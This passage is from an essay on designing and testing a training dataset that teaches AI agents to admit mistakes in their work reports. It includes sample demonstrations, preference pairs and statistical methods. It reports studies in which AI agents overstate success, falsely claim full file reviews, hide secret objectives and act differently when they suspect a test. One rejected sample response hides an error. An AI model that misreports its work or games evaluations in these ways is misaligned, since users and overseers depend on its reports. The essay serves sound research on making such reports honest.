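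Researchers could test whether stories teach a model values or only what to expect of AIs. They could write each story in two versions, one with an AI hero and one with a human hero, and train a separate model on each set. They could then give both models the same temptations in the role of Claude, an AI with another name, and a human employee. If the AI stories improved conduct only in the AI roles, the model trained on them had probably learned what to expect of AIs. If both sets of stories improved conduct in every role, and the improvement lasted even when good conduct required giving up more, learned values would be the better explanation.

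## Building and testing a dataset for one trait

A developer who wants to use these methods has to turn them into data and then find out which of them helped. The dataset in this section is an invented example, and nobody has trained a model on it. It is meant to teach a model to report its own mistakes during long tasks.

People who give an agent hours of work often see only its report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real conversations and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one case, an agent said it had fixed missing-table errors in a database. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's new routine had discarded every command it was supposed to run.

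A small dataset may be enough to teach something like this trait. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the assistant answers a factual question and the user then asks whether the answer was true. In half of them the answer is false and the assistant admits it. The researchers then gave the model tasks of 20 to 150 turns, some of which came with a secret objective, such as booking only one airline's flights, and instructions to hide it. When asked directly, the original model always denied having a secret objective. The trained model almost always admitted it, and almost never confessed to an objective it didn't have. But it pursued these objectives as often as before, and the tests didn't require it to disclose them without being asked.

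### One situation in four forms

The dataset starts from a written principle:

> Before you report on your work, check your account against the record of your actions. Say what you did, what you left undone and what you got wrong. People use your report to decide what to check themselves, so they won't look for a problem you hide. If someone may act on a mistake before you finish, tell them at once. Don't list mistakes you corrected before they affected anyone, and don't confess to mistakes you have no evidence of.

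The last sentence sets limits so that the model doesn't overdo it, as Gemini did with requests for clarification. The instruction to check the record is there because a model may not know it made a mistake. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to write a separate report after each task, with a reward only for honesty. The model more often failed to own up when it had been confused than when it had misbehaved on purpose.

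Now suppose that a museum's registrar asks an agent to enter the return dates from 240 loan agreements in a calendar and to email the lenders whose loans end soon. Near the end, the agent notices that it has been reading 04/05 as 5 April, although the agreements put the day first. It corrects 18 entries, but three lenders already have an email with the wrong date. A bare demonstration might be:

> All 240 return dates are in the calendar. I swapped the day and month in 18 of them and have corrected those. Three lenders got an email with the wrong date, and a correction is in your drafts.

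A demonstration with reasons takes the same action:

> All 240 return dates are in the calendar, but I swapped the day and month in 18 of them and gave three lenders the wrong date. I've corrected the calendar, but the lenders still have the wrong date and may already be booking couriers. They have no reason to question a date from the museum, and you wouldn't see the mistake in the calendar now. I've left a correction in your drafts instead of sending it, since you may prefer to phone them.

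In a near-miss preference pair, the chosen response could be the bare demonstration above. The rejected response is about as long and contains no outright lie:

> All 240 return dates are in the calendar. I tidied the day and month format in 18 of them. Three lenders got an email about their dates, and a follow-up is in your drafts.

A second pair guards against the opposite fault. Here, the agent corrects the 18 entries before anyone sees them or gets an email. The chosen response just says that the calendar is finished, while the rejected one apologises for each entry.

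The short story can describe what the agent considers and how it feels:

> By four o'clock the calendar was right, and nobody at the museum knew it had been wrong. The assistant went back over the afternoon anyway and found three emails from before lunch that gave lenders 5 April as the return date for their paintings. The date in the agreements was 4 May. The assistant could have just sent three cheerful updates, but one lender was a village church that would have to hire a van, and the church would ring Marit, the registrar. So the assistant began its report to her with the three lenders. Marit read it, swore mildly and picked up the phone. The assistant felt no need to add an excuse. Next, it asked her about another date it wasn't sure of.

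### The mix, the order and what to hold back

The developer can collect real mistakes by running the model on long tasks and comparing its reports with the logs. A teacher model, with the principle in its prompt, then writes the report that the model should have given. The developer deletes the principle from the prompt before training and applies the SFT loss only to the report, because applying it to the earlier steps would also teach the model to make the mistake. Li, Phuong and Tan, however, also trained on the false answers, knowing that this made the model less accurate.

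A reasonable first version might contain:

| Part | Number | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations with a mistake to report | 1,000 | Teach the behaviour |
| Demonstrations with nothing to report | 1,000 | Prevent false confessions |
| Near-miss preference pairs | 600 | Rule out concealment and needless apology |
| Short stories | 1,000 | Show the behaviour as part of a character |
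| Ordinary tasks | 2,000 | Reduce forgetting |

These numbers are guesses. The mistakes should cover the four categories Yang and colleagues found: misreported observations, evidence credited to the wrong source, overstated success, and faulty technical explanations. Overstated success should be the most common, since it made up 69% of the claims they classified.

Training begins with the stories, continues with the demonstrations and ends with DPO on the preference pairs. The ordinary tasks are spread over all three stages, and the order within each stage is random.

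The developer should set aside a fifth of the situations for testing before writing any responses. All four forms of a situation have to go in the same set, or the model could be trained on a story about the museum and then tested on the same situation. The developer should also keep some whole categories out of training, because training Claude on test-like scenarios lowered its measured misconduct without improving its results on broader audits. In this dataset, those categories are software tasks and mistakes about unread files.

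### A factorial experiment

If the full dataset works, the developer still won't know which parts mattered. A factorial experiment can show this by training models on every combination of several choices. This one has four:

| Choice | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Give reasons | Replace the reasons with neutral details about the work |
| Preference pairs | Differ only in how they report the mistake | Also differ in tone, layout and detail |
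| Stories | A character reports a mistake | The same characters, with no mistake |
| Order within each stage | Easy to hard | Random |

Four choices with two versions each make 16 combinations, and training each combination with two seeds gives 32 models. To measure the effect of including reasons, the developer compares the 16 models trained with reasons to the 16 trained without them. The other three choices are balanced across the two groups, so the developer can use the same 32 models to measure the effect of each choice. The developer also trains a few more models on the same number of tokens from ordinary tasks alone, to check whether any version of the dataset helps.

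For the order comparison, a situation could count as easy if the untrained model already reports the mistake in most of its attempts. If easy-to-hard order gives better results, the next test should use hard-to-easy order.

Everything else has to stay the same. Each version has the same number of examples and tokens, which is why neutral details replace the reasons. One teacher model writes all the responses. To keep quality equal, it should also rewrite every response the same number of times, since rewriting accounted for almost all of the improvement in the advice experiment by Kutasov and colleagues. Raters can then score the responses for accuracy and clarity, with the reasons or neutral details removed so that they don't know which version they are reading.

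### How many runs and how many models?

Suppose that one version of the dataset leaves a model hiding its mistakes in 15% of test runs, and another leaves it doing so in 10%. The number of runs needed for each is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

For a significance level of 5%, z_{α/2} is 1.96. For 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists, z_β is 0.84. This gives

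$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.1275 + 0.09)}{0.0025} \approx 680$$

With only 100 runs each, the developer would usually miss the difference.

But 680 runs of one model show only how that model behaves, just as testing one student 680 times shows little about a teaching method. A second model trained on the same data with another seed may behave differently. According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), the seed determines the order of the training batches and the starting values of some parameters, and comparisons across several seeds are rare because of their cost.

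After spending weeks trying to improve a dataset for reasoning in Greek, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. It scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a range wider than the effect of any change they had made to the data or the training recipe. More test questions would have measured each model more precisely but would not have reduced the variation between seeds. Their benchmark measured ability rather than conduct, so misconduct rates could vary more or less. Kumar and colleagues used three seeds in their safety experiments and reported the standard deviation across them.

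If τ is the standard deviation between seeds, and the developer trains k models and tests each one m times, the standard error of their average misconduct rate is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{p(1-p)}{km}}$$

More runs per model shrink only the second term. Suppose τ is 3 percentage points. With one model per version and 680 runs per model, the standard error of the difference is 4.6 points, so a 5-point difference could easily be chance. Unlimited runs would reduce the standard error only to 4.2 points. With 16 models per version and 100 runs per model, the standard error is 1.6 points, and the experiment would detect a 5-point difference almost 90% of the time.

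The factorial design is less precise at measuring whether one choice changes the effect of another, for example whether reasons help less when the model has also read the stories. The standard error of that estimate is twice as large, so equal precision would take four times as many models.

Published error bars often leave out the variation between seeds. Those in the beneficial-trait experiments by Jagadeesh and colleagues, for example, cover only variation between test samples. The calculation also assumes the runs are independent. A hundred runs on five scenarios provide less information than one run on each of a hundred scenarios, because a model tends to respond the same way to the same scenario.

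### Near transfer, far transfer and delayed tests

The three kinds of test that educational researchers use have close equivalents here:

| Test for students | Test for the model |
|---|---|
| Near transfer | New situations of a familiar kind, such as wrong dates in a hotel's bookings |
| Far transfer | Agentic tasks with tools and an unfamiliar kind of mistake |
| Delayed test | Both tests again after further training |

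OverclaimBench (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*) would be a good far-transfer test. Agents review collections of files, such as a company's payment software or a set of mathematical proofs. Logs record which files each agent opened, and reading even one line counts as opening a file. Across 12 models, agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of runs. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

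A developer should report thoroughness and honesty separately, because a combined score could hide a decline in one when the other improves. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate part of the work to other agents, more runs covered every file, but misleading reports became more common among the Claude runs that remained incomplete.

They also doubt that a narrow correction such as safety fine-tuning can solve the problem, because models are under pressure to appear successful throughout later training. OpenAI had tried to reduce its o3 model's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that work, still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete runs.

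The delayed test should therefore include reinforcement learning with a grader that is given only the final report, since this kind of training is the most likely to undo the trait. If the trait disappears, the developer could try supplementing that training with the honesty reports that Barak and colleagues describe. Their judge doesn't need the correct answer to the task, so the method can run in every reinforcement learning environment.

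### Models that recognise tests

A model may report its mistakes only when it suspects a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of the three developers of closed models did better than its predecessors. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences.

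It is less clear how often models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

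In the factorial experiment, models' recognition that they are being tested matters most if it differs between versions of the dataset. Stories about honest assistants might make a model quicker to suspect a test of honesty, which would raise its score even if it had not become more honest. The developer should measure recognition in all 32 models and include tasks taken from real use.

### Tests that are too easy or too hard

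A saturated test gives nearly every model the same score, so it can't show which of two good datasets is better. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, records an honesty score of 10 out of 10 in agentic coding when the model had a system prompt. The blackmail scenarios are also saturated, now that recent Claude models score zero on them.

Tests can also be too hard. In the delegation experiment, the GPT models gave misleading reports in nearly all their incomplete runs whether or not they delegated, so the test could hardly detect whether delegation made them worse. Before training 32 models, the developer should run each test on the starting model and drop any that the model almost always passes or almost always fails.

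### Errors by judge models

Logs can prove that an agent didn't open a file, but someone still has to decide whether its report admits this. That is usually another model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the relation between the true rate θ and the rate p that the judge reports:

$$p = \theta\, q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Here q₁ is the share of misleading reports that the judge catches, and q₀ is the share of honest reports that it passes. If these are 90% and 95%, true rates of 15% and 10% appear as 17.75% and 13.5%, so the difference shrinks from 5 points to 4.25. Detecting the smaller difference takes about 1,140 runs per version instead of 680.

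The developer can solve the equation for θ to correct the rates, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to calculate a confidence interval for the result. But *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a judge's error rates can depend on the transcripts it reads, so rates measured on one agent may be wrong for another. Suppose the judge catches 90% of misleading reports from models trained without reasons, but only 60% from models trained with reasons, because the latter sound more thoughtful. If both groups mislead in 15% of runs, the judge will flag 17.75% of runs from the first group and 13.25% from the second, so training with reasons will seem to reduce misleading reports even though it had no effect.

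People should label a random sample of reports from every version of the dataset. It also helps to give the judge less to decide. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, checks for violations mechanically first and uses a judge only for the remaining cases. More specific instructions can help the judge too. When Yang and colleagues gave a model their categories of false claims and told it to compare each claim with the log, it scored about 13 percentage points higher at classifying reports than when they only asked it to find unfaithful claims. Dataset builders could use the same procedure on the preference pairs, since popular preference datasets contain many misleading labels.

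### Results from one laboratory

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from companies that tested their own models with their own tools. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their results may depend on Anthropic's training infrastructure, evaluations and constitution, and that other base models may respond differently. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet and Haiku and have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. Li, Phuong and Tan used only one model and one seed.

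A developer could reduce this problem by running the experiment on open models from two families and publishing the data, the tests and the full results. Another team could then repeat it with a different teacher model and a different judge. The cheese experiment, which only partly held up when other researchers repeated it, shows why this is worthwhile.

### How broad should the training set be?

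If the trait doesn't transfer to new tasks, the obvious response is to train on a wider range of situations. The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues for this with an example from image recognition. A network trained on forks with three and five tines may recognize one with four, but is quite likely to misclassify one with two or six. The essay recommends including more kinds of decision in the data and more contexts for them. The museum dataset could add mistakes that would embarrass the user, mistakes that might get the agent replaced, and cases where the user clearly doesn't want to hear about a problem. It could also vary things that shouldn't matter, such as the length of the task or the language of the report.

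One explanation that Smyth and colleagues offer for false reports supports this approach. If training tasks are short enough that the model always finishes them, "finish the task" and "say that you have finished" earn the same reward. The model could learn either, and the difference shows only when a task becomes long or tedious. Adding tasks that the model often fails to finish would separate the two.

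Their other explanation implies that if the grader can't distinguish a finished task from a convincing report, a wider range of tasks gives the model more chances to earn rewards by pretending to have finished. The grader therefore has to see the logs as well as the report.

The essay gives three reasons for caution. Training on unusual situations costs money, so the examples will be thinly spread. They may also conflict with the rest of training. If most of that training rewards apparent success, a model that reasons well might decide that its few lessons in honesty don't describe its real goals. Broadening also does little about mesa-optimisation, where a model develops a goal of its own during training. Such a model might report its mistakes only while that served its goal.

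Broader training also leaves fewer tests of far transfer. For example, once the dataset includes unread files, OverclaimBench no longer measures far transfer. The developer should therefore decide which kinds of situation to keep out of training before seeing any results, and leave them out even if the model does badly on them.
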